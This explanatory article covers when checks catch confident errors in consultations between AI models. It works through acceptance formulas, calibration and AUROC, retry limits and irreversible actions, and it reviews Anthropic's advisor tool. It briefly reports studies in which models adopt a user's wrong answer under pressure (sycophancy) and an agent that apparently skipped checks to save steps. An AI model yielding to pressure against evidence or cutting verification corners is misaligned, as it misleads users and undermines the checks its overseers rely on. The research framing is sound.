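# Verifiability and consultation between AI models: when confident errors are caught and when they pass unnoticed

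## What makes a task verifiable, and what is a confident error?

In a consultation between AI models, one model (the actor) asks another (the adviser) for information or advice, then decides what to do with the reply. The actor carries out the task, uses tools and sees the results, while the adviser only supplies knowledge or guidance. Consultation helps most when the adviser knows something the actor does not, but that same gap makes it hard for the actor to judge the reply.

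Suppose an adviser reports that version 3 of a software library renamed the function `read_file` to `load_file`. One actor is writing a program and has the library installed. It runs the program with the new name and within seconds gets either the expected output or an error message that no such function exists. Another actor is writing a reference article about the library without any tools, so it can't run the code or open the documentation. Libraries rename functions often enough that the claim sounds plausible whether or not it is true. If the adviser made up the new name, the mistake reaches the article's readers.

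The claim is identical in the two cases, so its verifiability must also depend on the checker, including what the checker has access to, how much time it has, and what resources the check requires. A task is verifiable for a given checker if that checker can tell right answers from wrong ones with the access and time it has. Running the program and consulting the release notes are external checks, meaning tests whose results do not depend on a model's opinion. Asking the adviser whether it is sure is not an external check, because its answer is itself a model's opinion.

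Economists also use "verifiable" relative to who is checking. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of an insurance contract, which can refer to whether it rains tomorrow but not to whether someone feels discouraged tomorrow. The person knows whether they feel discouraged, but a court has no access to that information.

Even for one checker and one task, some claims are harder to test than others. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured the difference with logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, which pet the Dane owns. They defined the difficulty of checking a claim as the smallest number of clues that together contradict it. Within the same puzzle, one question could need a single clue and another as many as sixteen. In scripted messages, the user then insisted on a wrong answer. With extended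 reasoning switched off, eight models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations where one clue refuted it and in 29.7% where refuting it took four or more.

Two of the models also ran at maximum reasoning effort, and their rates on the harder questions fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. The claims and clues were the same, but the checker could do more work. However, checking and solving are hard to separate in this result, because models gave in far more often on hard puzzles they could not solve unaided (35.5% of conversations) than on ones they could (3.5%).

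### Why checking can cost less than solving

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. His first example is Sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying digits against the constraints and backing up whenever a choice leads to a dead end. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. Those 27 checks take the same effort however hard the puzzle was, because the checker doesn't have to repeat the search.

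This case favours consultation, because an actor can recognise a good answer even when it lacks the skill to find one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on biology tasks about reading frames (the stretches of a genetic sequence that a cell could translate into protein), models almost never produced a right answer themselves, but several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

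Checking an answer saves no work when the check has no shortcut. Wei points out that confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Much the same is true of facts recalled from memory. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as judges of answers. Relative to their accuracy as solvers, the models were more accurate judges on Sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics than on questions of world knowledge and specialist science, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. The article-writing actor has this problem when it judges whether `load_file` exists, because it has to rely on the same kind of memory that it asked the adviser to supplement.

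Some claims take far more work to check than to make. In another of Wei's examples, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does a population any good. Being slow and difficult to test is a different problem from having no test at all. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" groups unlike things together, as "non-raven" would as a category of bird.

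Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem is trivial, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so part of the work is done earlier. A copy of the release notes would help the article writer in the same way.

Quick checks can also mislead. If the program crashes because `load_file` does not exist, the advice is wrong. If the program runs, the advice is probably right, but `load_file` might be an older function that handles some files differently, which a short test would not reveal. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong answer. The reading-frame tasks have the same weakness, since a candidate can meet several easily checked conditions and fail only under a longer scan. Verifiability also depends on exactly what is claimed.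 In software security, an engineer can often quickly confirm that a particular hole is real once somebody has pointed to it, but no amount of testing may be enough to establish that a program has no holes.

People disagree about how far the asymmetry extends. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P for those it can also solve quickly. Most believe the two classes differ, which formalizes the intuition that checking is easier than solving. *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an objection that this establishes much less than people take from it. On this view, checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, but most real-world problems are not. The objection is fair to a point. Sudoku and unit tests show that easy checks exist, but not how often an actor will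 have one.

### Fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the available information fixes the right output. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. The reliability ceiling of the task is then

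R = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

and no model can exceed it, whatever its size. The shortfall has two parts:

1 − R = δᵣ + δᵤ.

The resolvable part, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a codebase or a fact in a database. The subjective part, δᵤ, comes from questions that more information would not settle, because the right output depends on the reader.

| Class | Condition | What it means | Examples |
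|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | δᵣ = 0, δᵤ = 0 | The prompt fixes the answer | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | δᵣ > 0, δᵤ = 0 | Missing information would fix the answer | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, code with an ambiguous specification |
| Unverifiable | δᵤ > 0 | No added information fixes the answer | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

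Many different programs can meet one specification, so for code "the answer" means any program that behaves as required.

Majumdar compares the scheme with complexity classes. Fully verifiable tasks correspond to P and ideally verifiable tasks to NP. For ideally verifiable tasks, the missing information serves as a certificate, the extra evidence that makes a quick check possible. Unverifiable tasks correspond to problems without an efficient checker. He warns that the mapping is "not a formal equivalence" because a prompt can fully determine an answer that is still impractical to compute.

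The classes describe tasks without considering who checks them. Under this scheme, the renamed function is ideally verifiable for both actors because a record somewhere settles the matter, yet only one of them can find out. The checker matters for subjective tasks too. The essay *LLM verification* (2025) lists whether a joke is funny among the things that are easy to verify, although humour would fall on the unverifiable side of Majumdar's line. They can both be right, because a reader knows at once whether a joke amuses them, but no fixed test can determine whether it will amuse everyone. For consultation, the scheme is most useful for separating a lack of access, which a tool or document can fix, from the lack of any settled answer.

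### Three ways to measure confidence

An actor without a check may fall back on how sure the adviser seems, and researchers measure that in several ways.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each possible next token a probability, called the token probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in `load_file` gives the probability of that exact string. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several variants of this measure, including averages that correct for length. The result depends on wording as well as fact, so a model that could phrase one answer in five ways spreads its probability over all five.

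Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in its own answer, such as "I am 95% sure". It is the easiest measure to pass between models, but it depends heavily on how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a verbal label, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The strongest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

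Consistency is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If the adviser answers the question about the library ten times and names `load_file` in nine of the answers, its consistency is 0.9. The idea is that a model that knows something should keep giving the same answer. However, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

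### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model states 80% confidence in each of a large set of answers and 80% of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

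AUROC measures how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three advisers that give the same ten answers but attach different confidence to them.

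| Adviser | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 0 | 0.71 |
| Overconfident | 99% on all | 95% on all | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The constant adviser is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. But its confidence scores don't help an actor tell which four answers are wrong.

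The two-level adviser is calibrated too: four of its five answers at 80% are right, and two of its five at 40%. Pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting ties as half gives 17/24, or 0.71.

The overconfident adviser is badly calibrated, and yet an actor that knew its habits could draw a line at 97% and catch every error.

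Real models come close to each of these patterns. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after adjustment, had a low calibration error mainly because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. Consistency had a higher calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 before it attempted mathematics problems and 0.79 afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes models nearer the overconfident row, which separate right answers from wrong ones well but are poorly calibrated.

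An AUROC of around 0.71 is too low to filter out most errors without losing many right answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model with that AUROC and a 25% error rate. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of its right answers.

### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer given with the same signs of certainty as a right one. Yona and colleagues describe it as "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". By either description, "possibly `load_file`, but check the release notes" is an ordinary error if the name is wrong, because the adviser has said where to check. A hedge is useful only if it is selective. An adviser that adds the same warning to every reply is a verbal version of the constant adviser, because the actor can't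 use the warning to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A well-calibrated system can still make confident errors. Jev, one of the systems audited in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), gave 819 answers in Portuguese with a confidence of 0.97 or more, and 6 of them were wrong. A calibrated system could have made up to about 25 errors in that range, so Jev was more accurate than its confidence implied. Even so, a user who relied on the 0.97 threshold would have had no reason to check those six answers.

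Whether an error counts as confident can depend on how confidence is measured. Suppose the adviser gives a wrong name, `load_file`, with a stated confidence of 95%, and produces four different names over ten attempts. The stated confidence is misleading, but the variation in its answers is an internal error signal, meaning information inside a model or in its output that separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Researchers also look for such signals by training a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict, for instance, whether its answer is wrong.

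If the adviser gives the same wrong name all ten times, it has made a self-consistent error, and asking again will not expose it. The actor could ask another model, but that helps only if the other model fails on different questions. Models have correlated errors when they fail on the same questions more often than chance would produce, often with the same wrong answer. A second adviser whose errors are correlated with the first's may well name `load_file` too.

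## Why does advice become reliable when the receiving model can test it?

Suppose an adviser gives the right name for a renamed function 40% of the time. An actor that uses every name it receives is also right 40% of the time. If the actor first runs the program with each name, it discards most of the wrong names and keeps most of the right ones, so more than 40% of the names it keeps are right. The exact share depends on the chance p that a piece of advice is right, the chance s that the check accepts right advice, and the chance f that it accepts wrong advice.

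### The acceptance formula

Take 1,000 suggestions with p = 0.4, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. Of the 400 right suggestions, the check accepts 380. Of the 600 wrong ones, it accepts 30. The actor is left with 410 suggestions, of which 380, or about 93%, are right. In general,

P(right | accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The numerator is the share of all suggestions that are right and that the check accepts, and the denominator is the share that the check accepts, right or wrong.

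Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the formula from Bayes' rule and also writes it in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see what the check contributes. If p is 0.4, the odds that the advice is right are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Acceptance multiplies those odds by s/f:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × s/f.

With s/f = 19, odds of 2 to 3 become 38 to 3, which is 0.93 again.

| p | s | f | s/f | Chance that accepted advice is right |
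|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0 | no limit | 1.00 |

When s and f are equal, accepted advice is exactly as reliable as it was before the test. The article writer comes close to this case, since it can only judge whether `load_file` sounds plausible.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested checks ranging from perfect to useless. A small model answered each of 512 school mathematics problems 32 times, and a grader chose among the answers. Single answers were right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect grader raised that to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts at random lowered the figure to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. With 50% flipped, the grader accepted right and wrong answers equally often, and the figure was 21.1%, no better than choosing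 at random.

The same check is also less useful on harder questions. At p = 0.05 there are 19 wrong suggestions for every right one, so a check that stops 95% of the wrong ones still lets through about as many wrong suggestions as right ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which 1% of proposed security findings are correct and a check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones. Only 48% of the accepted findings are then correct. Here a question is hard if the adviser is likely to get it wrong. A question the actor can't answer may be easy for an adviser with the right knowledge, in which case p is high and there are few wrong suggestions to catch.

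Reducing false acceptances usually helps more than avoiding false rejections. In the first example, halving f to 0.025 raises the reliability of accepted advice from 0.93 to 0.96, while raising s to 1 leaves it at 0.93. A low s also does harm by discarding right answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent whose fixes had to pass a model acting as judge. With only one attempt per software issue, the judge lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good fixes and the agent had no alternatives.

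An actor can also combine checks. If two checks make mistakes independently, their s/f ratios multiply, so two checks that each have s/f = 19 raise p from 0.05 to 0.95. Running a deterministic test twice on the same program adds nothing. Model judges often make the same mistakes, so combining their verdicts may also add little. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine on competition mathematics, drawing each verdict from a pool of eight judges. The majority accepted more of the right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so s/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The extra verdicts did help on a set of hard science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes.

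### Several attempts with a perfect check

A check also lets the actor go back for another suggestion when the first one fails. If each suggestion is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the check is perfect, the chance that at least one of N suggestions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If four independent suggestions each have a 0.4 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Each suggestion is still only 40% likely to work, but the receiving model needs only one that does and can find it by testing them.

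This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If an adviser gives the same answer every time, its chance of success stays at 0.4 however often the actor asks. Most advisers are somewhere in between. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough adjustment, in which k attempts whose successes have correlation ρ are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four attempts are worth 1.6, and the chance of success is about 0.56. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when repeated attempts are correlated, the standard formula gives an upper bound rather than a prediction.

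Unequal difficulty has the same effect, even if each attempt is independent. Suppose the adviser is right 75% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 40%, but four attempts with a perfect check succeed on 59% of questions instead of 87%. Most of the extra attempts go to the hard questions, which usually need far more than four.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves competition problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. Iyengar calculated this figure from the model's measured success rate on each problem and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Correlated errors between models limit the benefit of bringing in a different adviser. For one pair of models on MATH,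 mixing them would have gained 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it gained only 1.6.

Later attempts can also do better than independent ones if the adviser learns why the earlier ones failed. For example, if the actor sends back the error message "no function named `load_file`", the adviser can at least rule out that name. The formula doesn't account for this, and neither do the repeated-sampling experiments below, in which each attempt is made without information from earlier ones.

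### Producing a right answer and selecting it

Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is only useful if the actor can tell which attempt that is. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far coverage can exceed the rate at which a correct answer is selected, drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem from models of the time.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, voting and scoring models had to select answers without an answer key. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best selection method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

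Voting stalls when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 2% of the answers to a problem are right and 30% agree on the same mistake, drawing more answers only makes the mistake more certain to win. Scoring models could in principle do better, because right answers usually come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. When Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to easier school problems, they found that over 90% of it was sound. However, the scoring model they used did not detect enough of the difference between sound and faulty reasoning.

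The 56% needs careful interpretation because the same tests identified a successful fix and decided whether the issue counted as solved. A wrong fix that passed them would therefore count as a success, so the experiment shows what repeated attempts achieve when the check is right by definition. In ordinary use, an actor would also have to obtain such tests first.

The gap persists with much stronger models, although it can't be as large. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line jobs for agents. Single attempts succeeded 83.1% of the time, and perfect selection among the five would have raised this to 92.1%. Selection by another model raised it to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain.

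*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost to the method of choosing among programs and how much to weak tests. A small coding model wrote up to 500 programs for each task, and the system chose among them using tests that a model had also written. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the chosen program was right 54.7% of the time. The best possible use of the same test results would have raised this to 61.7%, so a better way of choosing could gain at most 7 points. In a further 18.6% of tasks, at least one candidate was right but the tests could not distinguish it from wrong ones, so recovering those tasks would require better tests.

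A model can do well at selecting answers without being good at judging them. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested models on questions about videos, points out that a strong model can beat a vote by working out the answer itself and picking the candidate that matches. A receiving model that can do this hardly needs an adviser. To separate solving from judging, the experiments compared each model's performance with and without the candidate answers. The weakest model gained the most from seeing them.

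### Retrying until an imperfect check accepts

With a perfect check, more attempts can only help. With an imperfect one, each new suggestion is also a new chance for a wrong answer to get through. Let q be the chance that the check accepts a given suggestion, right or wrong:

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

With p = 0.4, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, q is 0.41. The actor asks for suggestions until the check accepts one or the attempts run out. The chance that it ends with a right answer after up to N attempts is

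(ps / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

The first factor is the acceptance formula, which does not contain N. The second is the chance that the check accepts anything, and it grows with N.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Nothing accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 93% |
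| 10 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 93% |
| No limit | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 | 93% |

Retrying is worthwhile here because it more than doubles the number of right answers, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more trustworthy. An actor that passes the check on its tenth attempt has the same 7% chance of being wrong as one that passes on its first. At p = 0.05, an accepted answer has only a 50% chance of being right, however many attempts are allowed.

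*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that checking one answer repeatedly is different from checking a series of different answers. Several independent checks of the same suggestion add evidence about it, but the failure of nine earlier suggestions is no evidence for the tenth.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling on programming tasks. They let models keep writing programs until one passed the ordinary tests in the HumanEval benchmark, then ran the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

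They also found that accepted answers get worse as the number of attempts grows, which the table above does not predict. The table is based on the assumption that all questions are equally hard. If they aren't, a string of rejections is a sign that the question is hard.

Accepted answers become less reliable with each retry. With the same check as before, and the adviser that is right on 75% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, 93% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. This falls to 84% on the second attempt, because most of the easy questions already have an accepted answer, then to 70% on the third and 53% on the fifth. If an actor retries every question until an answer passes, 74% of all its accepted answers are right. Retrying gives it more right answers in total, but increases the number of wrong ones by a larger proportion.

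*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed the pattern in mathematics by having human experts re-mark accepted solutions. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. Unequal difficulty probably also explains part of the gap between the acceptance formula and the results of the earlier experiment with flipped verdicts. For a problem of average difficulty, the formula gives 70% at a 10% flip rate and 38% at a 30% flip rate, but *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measured 53.1% and 28.7%.

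How long to keep trying therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses c points, the actor should accept an answer only when its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). For c = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the actor in the example should stop after its second attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar result with real programs. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if the attempts themselves were free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

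Iyengar's newer results complicate one part of this account. The share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary HumanEval tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 work by Stroebl and colleagues, but they plotted a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are right, which was higher for strong models.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak adviser has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, and the check accepts every right answer. Accepted advice is then right 88% of the time from the weak adviser and 97% of the time from the strong one. The strong adviser's mistakes pass the tests much more often, perhaps because they are closer to being right, but it makes far fewer of them.

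So f depends on the adviser as well as the check. An actor that measured its tests against one adviser and then switched to a stronger one could badly underestimate how many wrong answers the tests let through.

### Mistakes that the actor cannot undo

All of these calculations assume that a failed attempt does no harm. That is reasonable when the actor runs a program with the wrong function name, gets an error and tries again, but not when the only way to test the advice is to act on it and the action deletes a database or sends a payment. If one wrong attempt does permanent damage, the chance of succeeding without damage is the chance that the first suggestion is right. In the running example that is 0.4 instead of 0.87, even with a perfect check, because the actor learns of the mistake only after the damage is done.

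*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an AI agent has in its working context from what it has changed in the outside world. The agent can always remove bad advice from its context by cutting the text back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some outside changes. Reading a file needs no reversal. Some changes can be undone exactly by an opposite action, while others have no remedy or only an impractical one.

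An undo command does not guarantee that an action can be reversed. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an agent can rely on restoring an earlier state only if it has kept the relevant information, has permission to restore that state, and has a recovery method that someone has shown to work. Recovery must also leave later work intact, and the action must not have had irreversible effects elsewhere.

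Few current systems meet that standard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the field, and even rarer for effects such as payments and deletions. Two widely used tests of agents that take actions, AppWorld and τ-bench, score whether an action was right but not whether the agent could have reversed a wrong one.

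An actor can often avoid the problem by first trying the advice on a copy, such as a duplicate of the database. The check then comes before any damage to the real system, and the actor can retry as freely as the formulas assume. However, advice that works on the copy can fail on the real system, and each difference between the two is another way for wrong advice to pass the check.

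## What do systems that pair an acting model with an advising model gain?

The calculations so far describe an adviser that supplies complete answers and a check that accepts or rejects each one. In working systems, the advice is often a plan or a warning, which the actor combines with its own work. Experimenters therefore rarely measure p, s and f. They compare the pair's success rate with the actor's success rate when working alone, and the pair can succeed more often for reasons unrelated to testing the advice.

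### How Anthropic's advisor tool works

*The advisor strategy* (April 2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a commercial tool for pairing an acting model with an advising one. The actor, which Anthropic calls the "executor", is a cheaper model (at first Haiku or Sonnet) that carries out the task and can consult a more capable one (Opus) along the way. In many other agent systems, a large model instead splits up the task and hands the pieces to smaller ones.

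According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for developers, a consultation goes as follows:

1. The actor decides that it wants advice and calls the tool. The call itself is empty, so it can't carry a question.
2. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the whole transcript, including the user's instructions, every tool call and result, and whatever the actor has just written.
3. The adviser reasons about the transcript and writes a reply, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a program to check its own claims.
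4. The server discards the adviser's reasoning and passes only the reply to the actor, which carries on with the task.

The actor can still include a question for the adviser by writing it just before the call. The adviser also reads the original error messages and file contents rather than the actor's summary of them. But it can't gather new evidence, so the actor has to do all the external checks. If a check fails, the actor can call the adviser again, with the error message now in the transcript.

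In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, the acting model also chooses when to consult the advising model. It tends to ask before committing to an approach or when an error recurs.

When the adviser is the newest Opus model, the server encrypts its reply, so the actor can use the advice but the developer can't read it. To count how often the actor accepts wrong advice, a developer needs an adviser that replies in plain text, such as Opus 4.8.

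### The company's results

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual with Opus 4.6 as adviser than alone, and cost 11.9% less per task. The benchmark has 300 software problems in nine programming languages, so the gain is about 8 problems.

The two runs differed in more than the adviser. When Sonnet worked alone, it could reason before answering, in a mode called adaptive thinking. When it worked with the adviser, it had thinking switched off and extra instructions for coding. The lack of thinking probably lowered the pair's score and the instructions may have raised it, so the 2.7-point difference does not isolate the effect of the advice.

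Haiku 4.5 gained much more on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take long web searches to answer. It answered 19.7% of the questions correctly alone and 41.2% with Opus as adviser. Thinking was off in both runs, and the pair did not get the coding instructions. On 1,266 questions, that is about 270 more right answers, too many to attribute to chance. The pair still scored 29% below Sonnet working alone, although it cost 85% less per task. Anthropic sells the tool and ran these tests itself.

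More consultation did not always help. Anthropic also tested a stricter prompt, instructing Haiku to consult before any substantive work. This prompt raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark by about 7.5 points compared with the tool's default instructions, but nearly the same prompt lowered accuracy on an internal browsing benchmark by about 4 points.

A short reminder to consult, sent before the actor's second turn, also had mixed effects. It raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On workloads where the actor would normally first consult on its seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic attributes this to premature calls, which give the adviser little to read and can displace better calls later. If so, the quality of the advice depends partly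 on how much evidence the actor has collected before consulting, whether or not the actor can test the reply.

### When the actor may overrule the adviser

Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding tells the actor to give the advice "serious weight". The actor may depart from the advice if it followed a step that failed, or if a primary source, such as the file under discussion, contradicts a specific claim. The prompt adds that a pass on the actor's own tests "is not evidence the advice is wrong".

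Both permitted grounds are external checks, although a failed step is not conclusive, because the actor may have carried out good advice badly.

The rule about self-tests covers a different situation. Suppose the adviser warns that a program loses the last record of any file that does not end in a line break, and the actor then runs its tests and they all pass. If none of the tests uses such a file, they would have passed whether or not the warning was right, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

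Taken literally, though, the rule goes too far. Suppose the adviser's warnings are right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the tests pass 95% of the time when the fault is absent. The odds form of the acceptance formula then gives the following:

| Kind of test | Chance of passing if the fault is present | Chance that the warning is right after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| General tests | 90% | 79% |
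| A test aimed at the fault | 5% | 17% |

Passing the general tests barely changes how credible the warning is, while passing the targeted test is good evidence that the adviser was wrong. The blanket rule is a sensible default if the tests that models write for themselves rarely cover the fault the adviser warned about.

When the actor's data conflicts with the adviser's advice, the prompt instructs the actor to call the adviser once more, state the conflict and ask which constraint decides. Anthropic reasons that the adviser had the evidence but may have given it too little weight. Another call can correct that oversight, but not a self-consistent error, which the adviser would repeat when asked again.

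### Planning or testing?

Anthropic describes single-turn questions as a weaker fit for the tool because there is "nothing to plan". An actor answering a single question also often has nothing to run to test the advice, but Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason. The remark is guidance on using the product, not a finding about verifiability, so it doesn't support the idea that advice helps when the actor can test it.

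Long coding tasks differ from single questions in two ways, because they call for a plan and also give the actor something to test. Comparing the two kinds of task therefore can't show which difference explains any gain from an advisor. BrowseComp has the same problem, since a long search benefits from a plan and the actor can check each suggestion against the web pages it opens.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the same pair on the same tasks under two conditions. The actor could run programs to test its work in one condition, but only read and edit files in the other. It would also do the tasks without the advisor under both conditions, and hidden tests would score every finished program. The invented figures below show what the results might look like.

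| Condition and explanation | Actor alone | With adviser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing allowed | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| No testing, if advice helps only through planning | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| No testing, if advice needs a check to be useful | 45% | 48% | 3 points |
| No testing, if advice can replace a check | 45% | 62% | 17 points |

Advice could be worth more when the actor can't run its program, because more mistakes are left for the adviser to find, even though the actor would also accept more bad advice.

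The experiment would also need to give the actor the same prewritten advice in both conditions. Otherwise, taking away the actor's tests would make the advice worse, because the adviser reads the transcript and would no longer see the test results. The experimenter could also plant false claims in the prewritten advice and count how many remain in the finished programs, which would measure false acceptance directly.

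### Advisers trained on checked results

An external check can also improve advice before the consultation, while the adviser is being trained. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to advise larger commercial models whose weights they could not change. The adviser wrote advice for a particular problem, the actor answered with that advice in its prompt, and the researchers scored the answer. Reinforcement learning then made the adviser more likely to write the kind of advice that had led to high scores.

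In one task, the actor received a person's tax details and the full filing instructions, and had to calculate the tax owed or refunded. It made a first attempt, the adviser commented, and the actor revised its answer.

| Actor | Adviser | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Untrained | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Trained | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 67.2% |
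| GPT-5.2 | Trained with GPT-4.1 mini | 85.6% |

The test set contained only 25 tax profiles, so the gain for GPT-5.2 is between four and five profiles on average. Even so, the pattern fits the acceptance formula. Training raised p, the chance that the advice is right, without giving the actor any new way to reject bad advice. The untrained adviser had a low p, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with its advice than without it. Asawa and colleagues had the actor answer first partly to guard against harmful advice, but that did not prevent the loss.

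Access to an environment does not always protect the actor either. In a software task, Gemini 2.5 Flash could run commands in the code repository and fixed 61.2% of issues alone, in an average of 19.1 steps. An untrained adviser instructed to save steps cut the average to 13.7, but the share of fixed issues fell to 52.6%. The agent may have skipped some of its own checks, although the experiment does not establish this. With a trained adviser, the share returned to 61.2%, with an average of 14.4 steps.

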